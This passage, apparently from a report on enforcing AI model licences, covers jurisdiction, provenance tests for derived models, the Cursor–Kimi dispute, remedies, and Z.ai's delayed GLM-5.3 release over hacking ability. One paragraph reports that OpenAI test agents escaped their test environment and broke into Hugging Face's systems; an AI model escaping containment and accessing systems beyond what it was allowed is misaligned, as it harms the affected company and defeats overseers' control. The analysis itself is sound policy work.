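Even a judgment against the Chinese army would have achieved little for Meta. US law protects a foreign army's military property from seizure, and in China, a court would have to enforce a Californian order against its own country's armed forces. The 2019 convention would not help even if both countries joined it, because it excludes the activities of armed forces and does not affect state immunity. A private contractor that built ChatBIT for the army would not have this immunity, so Meta would have had a better claim against it if it had assets Meta could reach.

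### How a contract can bring in the government

Moonshot's threshold for Kimi K3 creates the opposite problem. Large hosts must sign an agreement with Moonshot, and American regulators could act on that agreement, as Interconnected argued when the weights came out. A host that only downloads a model has no dealings with the developer. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official who works on trade controls, has suggested that such a download might be an exempt transfer of "information", and that it is unclear whether courts would let the government ban it. The statute behind most US sanctions contains an exemption for informational materials.

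A revenue-sharing agreement is much easier to classify. Under its rules on information and communications technology and services (ICTS), the Commerce Department can block certain technology transactions with companies from countries it calls foreign adversaries. A cloud company that signs a contract with Moonshot and pays it a share of revenue can hardly deny that there is a transaction. If the Treasury put Moonshot on a sanctions list, performing the contract would clearly be doing business with a sanctioned company.

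This argument is persuasive about sanctions but may overstate how much the contract matters under the ICTS rules. Those rules also cover the "use" of foreign technology, so the government could try to restrict K3 even if nobody had signed a contract. A contract still removes one of the host's best defences.

If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, a large cloud company serving K3 under such an agreement would probably drop the model. It could no longer pay Moonshot, and without an agreement it would have no permission to use K3 commercially. A small host below the revenue threshold, which never needed an agreement with Moonshot, could argue that nothing had changed for it.

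A licence condition can cause trouble even when no payment is involved. noze's *GLM-5.3* describes a similar clause in the GLM-5.3 licence from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Companies that sell model access and have group revenue above $10 billion must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use, and Z.ai decides what the review involves. The Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List in January 2025, so an American cloud company that gave Z.ai technical information for the review might need an export licence.

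### A company moves to Singapore

Suppose Marlow, a Texas company, accepts the Llama 4 licence and breaches it by using the model to write fake hotel reviews for paying customers. Marlow then sets up a subsidiary, Marlow Asia, which rents servers in Singapore and takes over the customers and the bank account. Marlow Asia downloads its own copy of the model from Meta and accepts the licence itself.

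| Question | Marlow in Texas | Marlow Asia in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Law of the contract | California | California |
| Law of copyright | United States | Singapore, for copies made there |
| Court | California for the contract; a US federal court for infringement | California for the contract; normally Singapore for infringement |
| Enforcement | Texas must recognise a Californian judgment | Singapore's own rules, usually limited to a fixed sum of money |

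The move changes which country's copyright law applies, how Meta would enforce its rights, and probably which court would hear infringement claims. The contract is still governed by Californian law and subject to California's courts. If Marlow Asia had never accepted the licence, Meta could rely only on Singapore's copyright law.

Singapore's courts can enforce a final Californian money judgment as a debt, because Marlow Asia agreed to be sued in California. They would not enforce a Californian order to stop writing reviews this way, so Meta would have to start a new case in Singapore to get one. If Meta's licence had named English courts instead, the 2005 Hague Convention would have required Singapore to enforce their judgment, in principle including a final order to stop.

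The parent company has gained less, because it is still bound by its own contract with Meta and has assets in Texas. Meta could sue it over the earlier reviews, and over later ones if the parent's own staff kept running the service from Texas.

Moving to another country may also change a customer's contract for hosted access. Tencent's terms for one of its hosted services use the customer's location to determine which Tencent company is the contracting party and which law governs. Qwen Cloud (2026) also bases the contracting company on the customer's location. Z.ai's *Terms of Use* (2026) are with a separate company, Jingsheng Hengxing Technology Pte. Ltd., so a customer with a complaint has to work out which company to sue. The provider can still close the account wherever the customer has moved.

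## Finding a breach and getting a remedy

A developer with a valid claim and a court to hear it still has to discover the breach. A provider that hosts its model can check accounts, payments and owners, and can usually read its customers' requests. The requests are the most useful evidence for behavioural use clauses because they can show what the customer is trying to do. If one account asks for two hundred posts about closed polling stations, each in the voice of a different voter, the provider can see that the customer is preparing a disinformation campaign. The provider sees less when a customer has negotiated terms that prevent requests from being stored, or when a reseller sends many people's requests through one account.

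The publisher of downloadable weights gets none of this information and depends on what users reveal. Some commercial breaches are easy to spot, since a host that sells access to Kimi K3 has to advertise it. Someone who passes off another developer's model as their own is harder to catch. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) notes that Hugging Face doesn't verify what uploaders enter as the parent model, and that over 60% of its models document no parent.

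A model's outputs occasionally reveal that it was copied. In June 2024 the developers of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a Chinese model that reads images, showed that Llama3-V, an American student project, could decipher characters on ancient bamboo strips. They had trained their own model on unpublished scans of those strips, and Llama3-V made the same mistakes as their model. The students apologised and withdrew Llama3-V.

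### Tests that identify a model

Investigators can't count on such luck, but they can compare tokenizers. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and different developers' tokenizers cut the same sentence differently. Hosted services usually report how many tokens a request used, so anyone can send the same texts to an unknown model and a known one and compare the counts. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) used this method on an anonymous hosted model. After the developer revealed what the model was, a comparison with the named version gave a difference of exactly 75 tokens on all four pairs of texts, as you would expect if both used the same tokenizer and one added a fixed block of hidden instructions. A match doesn't prove that anyone copied weights, however, because a company can train a new model with somebody else's tokenizer.

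Comparing the weights themselves gives much stronger evidence. The order of a neural network's internal units depends on the random numbers it started from, so unit 17 in one model generally won't resemble unit 17 in a model trained separately. Fine-tuning, however, leaves the units roughly where they were. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, match the most similar units in two models and check whether their positions agree. Among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the same design, they correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the fine-tuned models had gone through 750 billion tokens of further training, equal to 37.5% of the original training.

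Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this test by shuffling the model's units, which doesn't change its answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore built another test that realigns the units first. It still detected related models after the team had retrained entire layers from scratch, but it doesn't give an exact probability of error.

*modelDNA* turns earlier methods of this kind into a tool that anyone can run on a laptop. It samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model's weights and takes about two minutes. Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on 13 models with well-documented parents, and it identified the right parent every time. It produced no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models, but a sample that small is compatible with a true false-match rate of nearly 3%. Even at a 1% rate, a developer that scanned Hugging Face's 2.9 million repositories would get about 29,000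 false matches.

The tool also failed to match a model whose makers had increased its layers from 32 to 48, although it reported the mismatch in layers. And it can't detect distillation, because a student model shares no weights with its teacher.

Similarity scores can mislead people who don't know how unrelated models usually score. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that people argued for days over the number, which meant little until they saw that unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Models can also resemble each other because the same company trained them in the same way. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) found that three earlier methods recognised models with a shared base but couldn't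 reliably distinguish different-sized models in the same series from unrelated ones. It proposes a measure that separates all three groups. The shared base matters most in a licence dispute, and the earlier methods could already detect it.

### When only the answers are visible

A company that offers a fine-tuned model as a hosted service doesn't publish its weights, so the original developer has to judge from the model's replies whether it is a derivative. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send a suspect model thousands of short random prompts and record the first token of each reply. They then count how often that token matches the alleged parent's, and how often it matches those of a set of unrelated models. If it matches the alleged parent's significantly more often than any other model's, they conclude that the suspect is a derivative.

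Across more than 600 models, the test found 80–90% of the derivatives, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were derivatives. False positives almost disappeared when the researchers tested a single suspected parent, which is the usual situation in a licence dispute. But the largest models tested had only 4 billion parameters, while Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion. Nikolić and colleagues also warn that heavy retraining or deliberate disguise can cause the test to miss a derivative.

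*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test, with exact error probabilities, for whether one model descends from another. Language models remember text from late in their training slightly better than earlier text. If a suspect model predicts the developer's training examples better the later they came in the developer's training run, it probably descends from the developer's model. An independent model would show no such pattern, because the developer shuffled the examples at random.

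They tested more than 40 fine-tuned models. For all but six, the chance of seeing such a strong pattern in an unrelated model was about one in 100 million or less. The three with the weakest pattern had lost much of their quality in fine-tuning. But a developer that uses this method as evidence has to disclose at least part of its training data and its order. Many won't want to, because the same records could help authors who are suing over copyright.

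Identifying a model from posted text is harder. One version of the test needed several hundred thousand tokens, which rules out tracing a handful of social media posts. Another worked with a few hundred tokens, but the developer had to retrain copies of its model, and the test lost its power after fairly modest fine-tuning.

Developers can also plant a fingerprint before release by training the model to give a secret reply to a secret prompt. These fingerprints vary greatly in how well they survive later changes to the model. In tests reported in *KinGuard* (2026), two rounds of ordinary fine-tuning completely erased one older kind, while fingerprints made with the paper's new method largely survived both fine-tuning and merging with other models.

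Similar tests already work on commercial services. *KBF* (2026) checks whether a reseller supplies the model it advertises by asking for obscure numerical facts that the real model only just knows. The test caught all 155 substitutions the researchers set up and raised no false alarms. Seven of 28 real resale services gave answers inconsistent with the advertised model, and most of those seven claimed to offer the more expensive Claude models. Moonshot could use a test like this to find out whether a service with an invented brand name runs Kimi.

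These tests identify the model, but none shows what people use it for. Suppose a call centre fine-tunes a model to summarise complaints, and a security firm fine-tunes the same model to search private messages for political opinions. A perfect lineage test would give the same result for both. McDuff and colleagues make a similar point about software that scans code for licences, and describe tools for tracking adherence to use clauses as "severely lacking". They suggest a public system for reporting violations. Evidence of purpose usually comes from people, such as a former employee, a victim, or researchers who describe their own work, as the ChatBIT team did.

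### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

The coding-tool company Cursor launched its Composer 2 model on 19 March 2026. The announcement gave prices and benchmark scores but did not mention that Cursor had built the model from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Users soon reported that a model name visible through Cursor's API address pointed to Kimi. In the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, one of them quoted the licence's rule that high-revenue products must display the Kimi name and asked why Cursor hadn't followed it.

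According to BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?*, Moonshot's tokenizer team found that Composer 2's tokenizer was identical to Kimi's. The team concluded that Composer 2 was a further-trained Kimi and publicly asked one of Cursor's founders about licence compliance and payment. They later deleted the posts.

Cursor then confirmed the origin. Lee Robinson, a vice-president, said only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, 2026). Co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog". On 20 March, Moonshot's official account congratulated Cursor and said Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

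Cursor was probably over the licence's revenue threshold, since it had reported more than $1 billion in annualised revenue the previous November. BestHub argues that Cursor clearly exceeded the threshold because investors valued it at $29.3 billion, but the threshold doesn't depend on valuation. Exceeding it doesn't establish a breach, because a private agreement can waive any term of a public licence, and Moonshot didn't say in its statement whether the partnership replaced the display rule. No court considered the question.

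The case shows how an intermediary can hide a lawful arrangement from the developer's employees. Moonshot's technical staff could recognise their model, but apparently didn't know that Fireworks AI had a contract covering Cursor's use. Fireworks ran the systems that generated Composer 2's practice sessions during training, so it knew the customer, the model and much of the work. A developer could use its contracts with such companies to ask for information about who uses its weights. This wouldn't help against a company that runs the weights on its own machines.

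Public criticism got Cursor to admit the origin of its model within days, much faster than a lawsuit could have. But Cursor sells to programmers, many of whom care about licences and know how to inspect software. An insurer that used Kimi in its claims department would not have an audience like that.

The embarrassment doesn't seem to have hurt Cursor much either. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that SpaceX obtained the right in April to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and that Cursor was already training new models from scratch, which would free it from Moonshot's licence terms.

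### Removing access and removing copies

A hosted provider that finds a breach can close the account the same day. The customer may open another, but in the meantime its product stops working.

The nearest equivalent for weights is to ask a website to remove a copy. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a copyright owner can send the website a notice, and the website usually takes the file down to avoid liability. If the uploader objects, the website must restore the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. A developer can get a copy removed quickly without proving that it owns copyright in the weights, but only if nobody objects. Meta faced this difficulty in 2023 when it sent notices over the first Llama model.

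Hugging Face can also remove a model because it disapproves of it. Gorwa and Veale (2024) describe a case from 2022 in *Moderating model marketplaces*. Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss researcher, trained an open model on more than 130 million posts from the extremist forum 4chan, let it post there more than 30,000 times, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, which had no content policy for such a case. Three days after the upload, the company's chief executive suggested keeping the model online with warnings and without its one-click demonstration, but the staff eventually blocked it completely.

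GPT-J, the open model Kilcher had used, had no licence term banning hate speech, so a licence claim would have failed. Hugging Face could block Kilcher's model without such a claim because it controls its own website. The block kept casual visitors out, but people who had already downloaded the model kept their copies. Hugging Face also can't see how people use an ordinary model after downloading it, so this remedy works best when a model's description makes its harmful purpose obvious.

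### What a court could order

Many licences let the developer terminate them after a breach. Meta's Llama licences then require the user to delete the model and stop using it. If copyright covers weights, anyone who makes further copies after termination infringes it. If it doesn't, the duty to delete is only a contractual promise, which Meta has to ask a court to enforce. BigScience's Open RAIL-M reserves a right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise", but BigScience can't disable a file on someone else's disk.

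An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, can be very costly for a company that has built a product on a model. To get one from an American court, the developer has to show that it faces harm that money can't repair, that the balance of hardship favours an order, and that an order wouldn't damage the public interest. A developer whose model is used to write malware could argue that money can't repair the damage to its reputation. An injunction is harder to get for a developer that wants 30% of a host's revenue, because it has already expressed its loss as a sum of money.

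Damages for breach of contract put the developer where it would have been if the user had kept the promise. For an unpaid fee, this is roughly the fee plus interest. Damages for a missing label are much harder to calculate, because nobody knows how many customers Moonshot would have gained from a label in Cursor's menu.

Copyright owners can recover more, because they can also claim the profits from the infringement. An American court can instead award a fixed sum of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, but only if the owner registered the copyright in time. That limit covers all copies of a work, so a company that illegally ran one model on a thousand servers would owe at most $150,000 under this rule. Registration is also an obstacle, because American developers generally have to apply to the Copyright Office before they can sue, and they would have to identify a human author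 of the weights.

### Who may sue

In the United States, only the copyright owner or someone with an exclusive licence can sue for infringement, and normally only the other party to the agreement can sue for breach of contract. The people whom behavioural use clauses are supposed to protect therefore cannot enforce those clauses unless a court treats them as third-party beneficiaries, meaning outsiders who have a right to enforce the contract.

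A California case may show how far that idea extends. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit, bought a Vizio television in 2018 and found that it ran on software licensed under version 2 of the GPL. It asked for the source code, considered the response inadequate and sued in 2021. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026) explains that the Conservancy is suing as a customer, not as an author of the software. It wants the code and has asked for no money.

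Vizio argued that copyright law overrode the claim. A federal court disagreed and sent the case back to state court, because a promise to hand over source code is an extra element that copyright doesn't contain. In December 2023 Judge Sandy Leal refused to end the case in Vizio's favour. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge dismisses Vizio's call for summary judgment* (2024) treats her order as accepting that consumers can enforce the GPL, but later rulings left the issue open.

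In December 2025 the judge ruled for Vizio on a narrower question. She held that version 2 of the GPL requires companies to share code, but does not require them to let customers reinstall modified versions or to ensure that the television still works afterwards. The Conservancy replied that it had never claimed the GPL required the television to keep working.

The latest ruling, on 17 February 2026, sent the main questions to trial. The judge left open whether buyers are third-party beneficiaries, partly because the two sides dispute the licence's purpose. The Conservancy also says it has a direct contract with Vizio, because Vizio's menu offered the source code and a Conservancy employee accepted. The judge first leaned towards the Conservancy on that point, according to the Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC*, but in February she found the parties still disputed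 who made the request and when. The trial was due in August, but the Conservancy's case page now lists it for late 2026.

A win for the Conservancy would help victims of AI misuse less than it might seem. The GPL passage quoted by Orange County Superior Court (2025) lets distributors comply by offering the source code to "any third party", whereas a clause against harassment offers nothing to the person harassed. California's highest court held in 2019 that an outsider can enforce a contract only if benefiting people like them was a motivating purpose of the parties. BigScience could say it wrote the clause to protect people, but the company that downloaded the model may have wanted only a free model.

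Henderson and Lemley had found no lawsuit over a responsible-use clause by 2025. Public disputes, such as those over Llama3-V, ChatBIT and Composer 2, led to a withdrawal, a public rebuke and an acknowledgement, respectively. This is weak evidence about what courts would do, because developers choose which claims to bring and many agreements resolve disputes privately. But a company deciding whether to comply has no example of a rival that ignored such a clause and faced a heavy penalty.

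### When compliance pays

A simple calculation shows how the obstacles combine. A company that cares only about money complies if

*gain from the breach < P(detected) × P(reachable) × P(developer wins) × loss*

The gain is what the company makes or saves by breaking the licence. The three probabilities are the chances that the developer notices the breach, that it can then bring the company or its assets before a court, and that it then sues and wins. The loss is everything the company would suffer from losing the case.

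Suppose a host would save $3 million by not paying for a commercial licence, and the probabilities are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. Their product is 0.12, so the loss has to exceed $3 million ÷ 0.12, or $25 million, before compliance pays.

Ordinary damages won't reach that figure. If the court orders the host to pay only the $3 million it should have paid anyway, the host's expected loss is $360,000. An injunction could reach it, because a host that earns $40 million a year from the model and needs eight months to replace it would lose about $27 million in revenue, though less in profit.

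The table keeps the gain at $3 million and changes the circumstances. The probabilities are illustrative.

| Situation | Detected | Reachable | Developer wins | Loss needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | $25 million |
| Company advertises the model openly | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | $12.5 million |
| Company keeps its business and assets out of reach | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | $150 million |
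| Signed contract with inspection rights and arbitration | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | $4.6 million |
| Hosted provider closes the account | 0.5 | Not needed | Not needed | $6 million |

The signed contract does so well because it improves all three probabilities, which helps explain why Moonshot wants large hosts to negotiate. Account closure and bad publicity need only detection, so a company that would lose $6 million in sales when users discovered the breach has as much reason to comply as one facing a $25 million loss in court. The formula leaves out companies that comply because their lawyers or customers insist, and these may well be most large firms.

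Licensors have much less to gain from enforcing behavioural use clauses. Suppose a debt collector uses a Llama model to write threatening letters to 4,000 people who owe nothing, and collects $600,000 from them. Meta's policy forbids this, but Meta has lost no sales or fees. Even if Meta detects the breach, manages to sue the company and wins, a court might award it only a dollar. The people who paid can sue the collector for fraud, but under ordinary law rather than Meta's licence.

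The remaining remedy is an injunction, which could stop the collector from using Llama for the next batch of letters, but Meta would have to pay its lawyers to get it and would receive no money. The collector would not lose the $600,000 under the licence and could switch to a different model. If switching takes an engineer two weeks and costs $10,000, the loss in the formula is roughly $10,000.

A developer could try to recover more by writing a fixed sum into the licence, such as $50,000 for each forbidden use. American courts generally refuse to enforce such a sum if it bears no reasonable relation to the harm the developer could expect to suffer, which here is close to nothing. English law is more flexible. A 2015 decision upheld an £85 parking charge although the car park's operator had lost nothing. Since then, English courts have asked whether the sum is out of all proportion to the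 claimant's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. A developer could argue that it has such an interest in keeping its model away from fraud, but it could recover the sum only if it had a contract with the fraudster.

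## What licences can and cannot do for safety

A licence can prevent harm without ever reaching a court if the people who would cause the harm obey it anyway. Anyone who counts on licences for safety is relying on some or all of these assumptions:

1. People who might do serious harm read the licence and worry about breaking it.
2. Without the restricted model, they can't get an unrestricted one that does the job as well.
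3. Somebody will enforce the licence for the public's sake.
4. Developers can get large companies between them and the users, such as cloud hosts, to control access.

The first three depend on each other. A restriction deters users only if they care about it and have no easy substitute for the model, and few will keep caring if nobody ever enforces it. The fourth could hold even if the others fail, because a host that checks its customers can stop people who have never read a licence.

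### Which users a licence affects

Criminals who break into hospitals through a flaw in their remote-access software and demand a ransom already risk long prison sentences for hacking and extortion. The threat of a claim for breach of contract does nothing more to deter them, and the developer would have to find them first. A hostile intelligence service has even less to fear, because its own country's courts are unlikely to help a foreign developer. The Chinese researchers who built ChatBIT described their use of Llama 2 in a published paper, so the licence's ban on military use evidently didn't worry them enough to hide it.

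A licence has more effect on a small firm that means no harm, provided the firm sees the terms. A recruitment agency, for example, might want software that scores applicants' emotions from video interviews. If a list of forbidden uses appears before the download, the owner may drop the idea or at least ask a lawyer. But restrictions often disappear when developers adapt models or build them into applications, so the agency may well get the model from a page that shows no terms.

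Large firms with legal departments pay the most attention to use restrictions. A lawyer at an insurance company has little to gain from approving a use the licence forbids, even if she doubts a court would enforce the clause. The same caution can make firms give up harmless uses. A hospital group might abandon a tool that sorts X-rays by urgency because it can't tell whether a clause on medical advice covers the tool. Regulators, journalists and employees already watch large firms, so the licence prevents additional harm mainly where a use is lawful and outsiders wouldn't notice it.

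Even users who obey a licence may switch to a model without its restrictions. In an invented example, 100 companies want to search their employees' private messages with a model whose licence forbids it. Forty read the licence, and 30 of those are willing to obey it. If 27 of the 30 then search the messages with a model under Apache 2.0, which has no such restriction, the licence has prevented three cases of surveillance. For ordinary tasks like searching messages or writing propaganda, unrestricted models are plentiful and good enough.

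Cloud hosts matter because each one decides how thousands of other companies can use a model. Moonshot's deals over Kimi K3 show that hosts will negotiate about money, but it is less clear that they would police their customers on a developer's behalf.

### GLM-5.3 and the delayed weights

The licence for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, sets a security condition for the largest hosts and requires almost nothing of anyone else. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because of what it could do to computer systems. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained it to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The model also became much better at turning flaws into working attacks, an ability that Z.ai acknowledges in its model card "developed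 faster than we expected".

Z.ai tested the two skills separately. On CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, against 77.2% for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. It was slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (83.8%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%). On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in attacking real software, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, against 24.4% for GLM-5.2. The two American models were still well ahead, at 78.0% and 76.5%.

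During the delay, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments. It also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

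Sources give different release dates for the weights. noze gives 25 August, three days before Z.ai's deadline. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported on 29 August that Z.ai had announced the release the evening before, and the German site KIberblick (2026) also gives 28 August. The later date is more likely because it matches Z.ai's announcement. A developer can create a Hugging Face repository some days before making it public, which might explain the earlier date.

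Z.ai has since delayed another release. On 23 November 2026 it opened GLM-5.4 to subscribers of its coding service and said API access would follow a safety assessment, according to 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). The weights were to come after "necessary safety hardening", according to a statement quoted in Willison's *GLM-5.4* (2026). This delay was also short, and by 2 December the French company Mistral was offering GLM-5.4 on its own European cloud.

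### Which risk the security review reduces

The GLM-5.3 licence follows the MIT text almost word for word and adds one condition, the security review for companies that sell model access and have more than $10 billion in group revenue. This revenue threshold is 500 times the $20 million in Moonshot's K3 licence.

Accounts differ on what triggers the review. noze, which read the licence, reports that such a company must pass the review before any commercial use. Z.ai's Li Zixuan, quoted by IT之家, said a review is necessary only if the company plans to offer GLM-5.3 to outsiders as a model service. A big cloud company that used GLM-5.3 only to look for bugs in its own code would need a review under the first account but not the second.

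The best safety argument for the clause starts from the protections Z.ai added during the delay. The refusal training is part of the weights, so everyone who downloads the model gets it, though they can train it away. Request screening and monitoring are separate systems that work only if a host runs them. Z.ai therefore has a good reason to check hosts. It can't inspect hundreds of them, so it makes some sense to begin with those that serve the most customers.

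For example, a review might find that a cloud provider planned to let new customers send GLM-5.3 unlimited requests after giving only an email address. Z.ai could refuse permission until the provider verified customers and flagged attempts to write exploits. This would reduce the risk of an amateur using the model through a well-known cloud service to attack a company.

The criminals attacking hospitals could avoid the review by using a small host, which the clause doesn't cover, or by running the model themselves. At 753 billion parameters, GLM-5.3 is far too big for an ordinary computer. It needs at least 217 gigabytes, according to KIberblick, which three 80-gigabyte accelerators could just hold. At an assumed rent of $4 an hour per accelerator, that costs less than $300 a day, a small sum for a gang that expects a ransom. A cloud company that rents out bare machines isn't selling access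 to a model and doesn't normally see the prompts.

Axios notes that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the weights once they were public. The licence lists no forbidden uses, and a host below the threshold has no duty to screen anyone.

### The commercial reading

A clause that obliges the world's largest cloud companies to get Z.ai's permission also helps Z.ai negotiate. Z.ai sets the terms of the review, so a host can't simply meet a published standard and go ahead. 钛媒体's *GLM-5.3上架Amazon，智谱打开海外收入分成通道* reports that on 6 October, less than six weeks after the weights came out, Amazon added GLM-5.3 to Bedrock and agreed to share revenue with Z.ai based on customers' use of the model. Z.ai had similar agreements with several other foreign cloud companies and with Alibaba's cloud business. Huawei's cloud already listed the model and had agreed in principle to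 a comparable deal.

AWS's *Z.AI* page lists GLM-5.3 among the Bedrock models, but neither Amazon's list nor 钛媒体's report mentions a security review. Z.ai may have done one privately. The view that its licence is meant to serve safety will become much more convincing if Z.ai publishes its review criteria or turns down a large host that was willing to pay.

The threshold fits the commercial reading better. A host's danger depends on whom it serves and what it checks, and its parent's revenue is a poor guide to either. An anonymous service that accepts cryptocurrency would be far more useful to the criminals than Amazon, which already asks customers who they are. On the other hand, Z.ai didn't write a fee into the licence, and a lower threshold would have covered more hosts that could pay. The delay and the refusal training are better evidence that Z.ai took the risk seriously, since both had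 drawbacks for the company and neither gave it power over Amazon.

### Permissively licensed substitutes

The second assumption, that users can't find an unrestricted equivalent, barely applies to GLM-5.3, because almost everyone may use GLM-5.3 itself. Even a large host that refused the review would have alternatives. DeepSeek publishes V4-Pro under the MIT licence, and its August version scored 83.3% on CyberGym in Z.ai's comparison, 1.2 points behind GLM-5.3. GLM-5.2 is also under MIT, and SemiAnalysis quotes its model card as advertising "no regional limits, technical access without borders". In June, Stegmüller's *GLM-5.2* described the model as about as good as OpenAI's and Anthropic's at finding flaws.

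The substitutes are weaker at writing attacks. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as GLM-5.3, and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%. A restriction on the best open-weight model could therefore deny users a real advantage for a while. But GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from further training. A group with enough money and skill could start from the MIT-licensed GLM-5.2 and try to make similar gains without accepting Z.ai's newer licence.

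Z.ai also offers its own substitute, GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 321 billion parameters and a plain MIT licence. By 2 September, Hugging Face had recorded 441,348 downloads of Flash and 94,403 of the full GLM-5.3, according to noze. Flash is easier to run and seems to have come out earlier, so its lead doesn't show that users were avoiding the security clause. A later version of the model card listed 410,074 downloads of the full model in a month. Download counts can overstate the number of users, because one company may download the same files many times.

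The danger these copies pose is harder to judge. In August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with near-leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the threat may be smaller than such warnings imply, and cites a joint test of Kimi K3 by the American and British AI safety institutes in July. The most serious outcome was for a model to run code of its own choosing on the target. K3 did this in none of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest proprietary models, with their safeguards off, did it in 20 on average. That is reassuring about K3, but GLM-5.3, released a month later, scored much higher on the same benchmark.

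### Other ways to reduce the same risk

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their most capable hacking models private and require organisations to register before using them. Criminals would need a convincing false company or access through somebody else's account. The resale market for Claude shows that people do get such access, but the provider can close the account in the middle of an attack and may have records to give the police.

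Such controls also hinder people defending their systems. Agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios, guardrails on American models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help with its investigation, so it used the downloadable GLM-5.2. An investigator needs to ask the same questions about an attack as the attacker did. Registration can give known defenders access, but only if they registered before the emergency.

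Developers can also make the model itself worse at cyberattacks. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. This doubled its failure rate, but the model still passes about four times in five. Its predecessor scored 33%, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement the new model would otherwise have shown.

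Unlike a licence, filtering training data affects every copy of a model, whether or not the user has seen the terms or got the file from the developer. Someone with suitable material could try to train the missing skill back in, and GLM-5.3 shows how much later training can add. An intelligence service could probably do this. A small criminal group would find it harder, but could wait for someone else to publish the retrained model.

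A delay before release helps if defenders use the time. Z.ai reports that GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity and some in the Linux kernel. If the maker of the hospitals' remote-access software fixes the flaw before the criminals get the model, the attack fails against every hospital that has installed the update. Two weeks is a short time to fix the flaw and install the update. Hospitals often run old software, and some would still be exposed months later.

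Criminal law already forbids the attack, whatever the licence permits. It applies even if the attackers never clicked "I accept" and the weights carry no copyright, but enforcing it depends on the police finding the attackers in a country that will prosecute or extradite them. A legislature could also require every host of a model with strong hacking capabilities to verify its customers. Such a law could cover the small hosts that Z.ai's clause leaves out, but it would not cover people who run the model on rented machines.

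### Laws that require or discourage licence terms

California has made certain licence terms compulsory. Its AI Transparency Act covers providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users, and legislators delayed its start from January to 2 August 2026. A provider must put a hidden marker in the images, video and audio its system creates, so that people can identify where the files came from. If it licenses the system to another company, the contract must require that company to keep the system capable of adding the marker.

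A provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed this capability, and the licensee must then stop using the system. For example, if an advertising agency strips the marker out of an image generator it has licensed, and the provider finds out on Monday morning, the provider has until Friday morning to revoke the licence. If the agency keeps using the system after that, California's attorney general, or a lawyer for a city or county, can ask a court to stop it. The provider itself risks a penalty of $5,000 for each violation.

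The act gives somebody other than the developer the power and the motive to enforce a licence term, which is what the third assumption requires. The licensee's duty to stop also comes from statute, so it shouldn't depend on whether the weights qualify for copyright. But the provider's duty to revoke applies only to what it knows, which is little once the weights are public, and revoking a licence doesn't delete the licensee's copy. It is also doubtful whether somebody who downloaded an unofficial copy counts as a licensee. An amendment deals with part of this problem by regulating websites that offer model weights for download. From January 2027, they may not knowingly make available a system that lacks the markers.

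European rules push developers in the opposite direction. The EU's AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some requirements, including those to produce technical documentation and appoint a representative in the EU. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model loses the exemption if its licence allows only research or non-commercial use, restricts use above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Llama 4 and Kimi K3 would not qualify, and GLM-5.3 probably wouldn't either.

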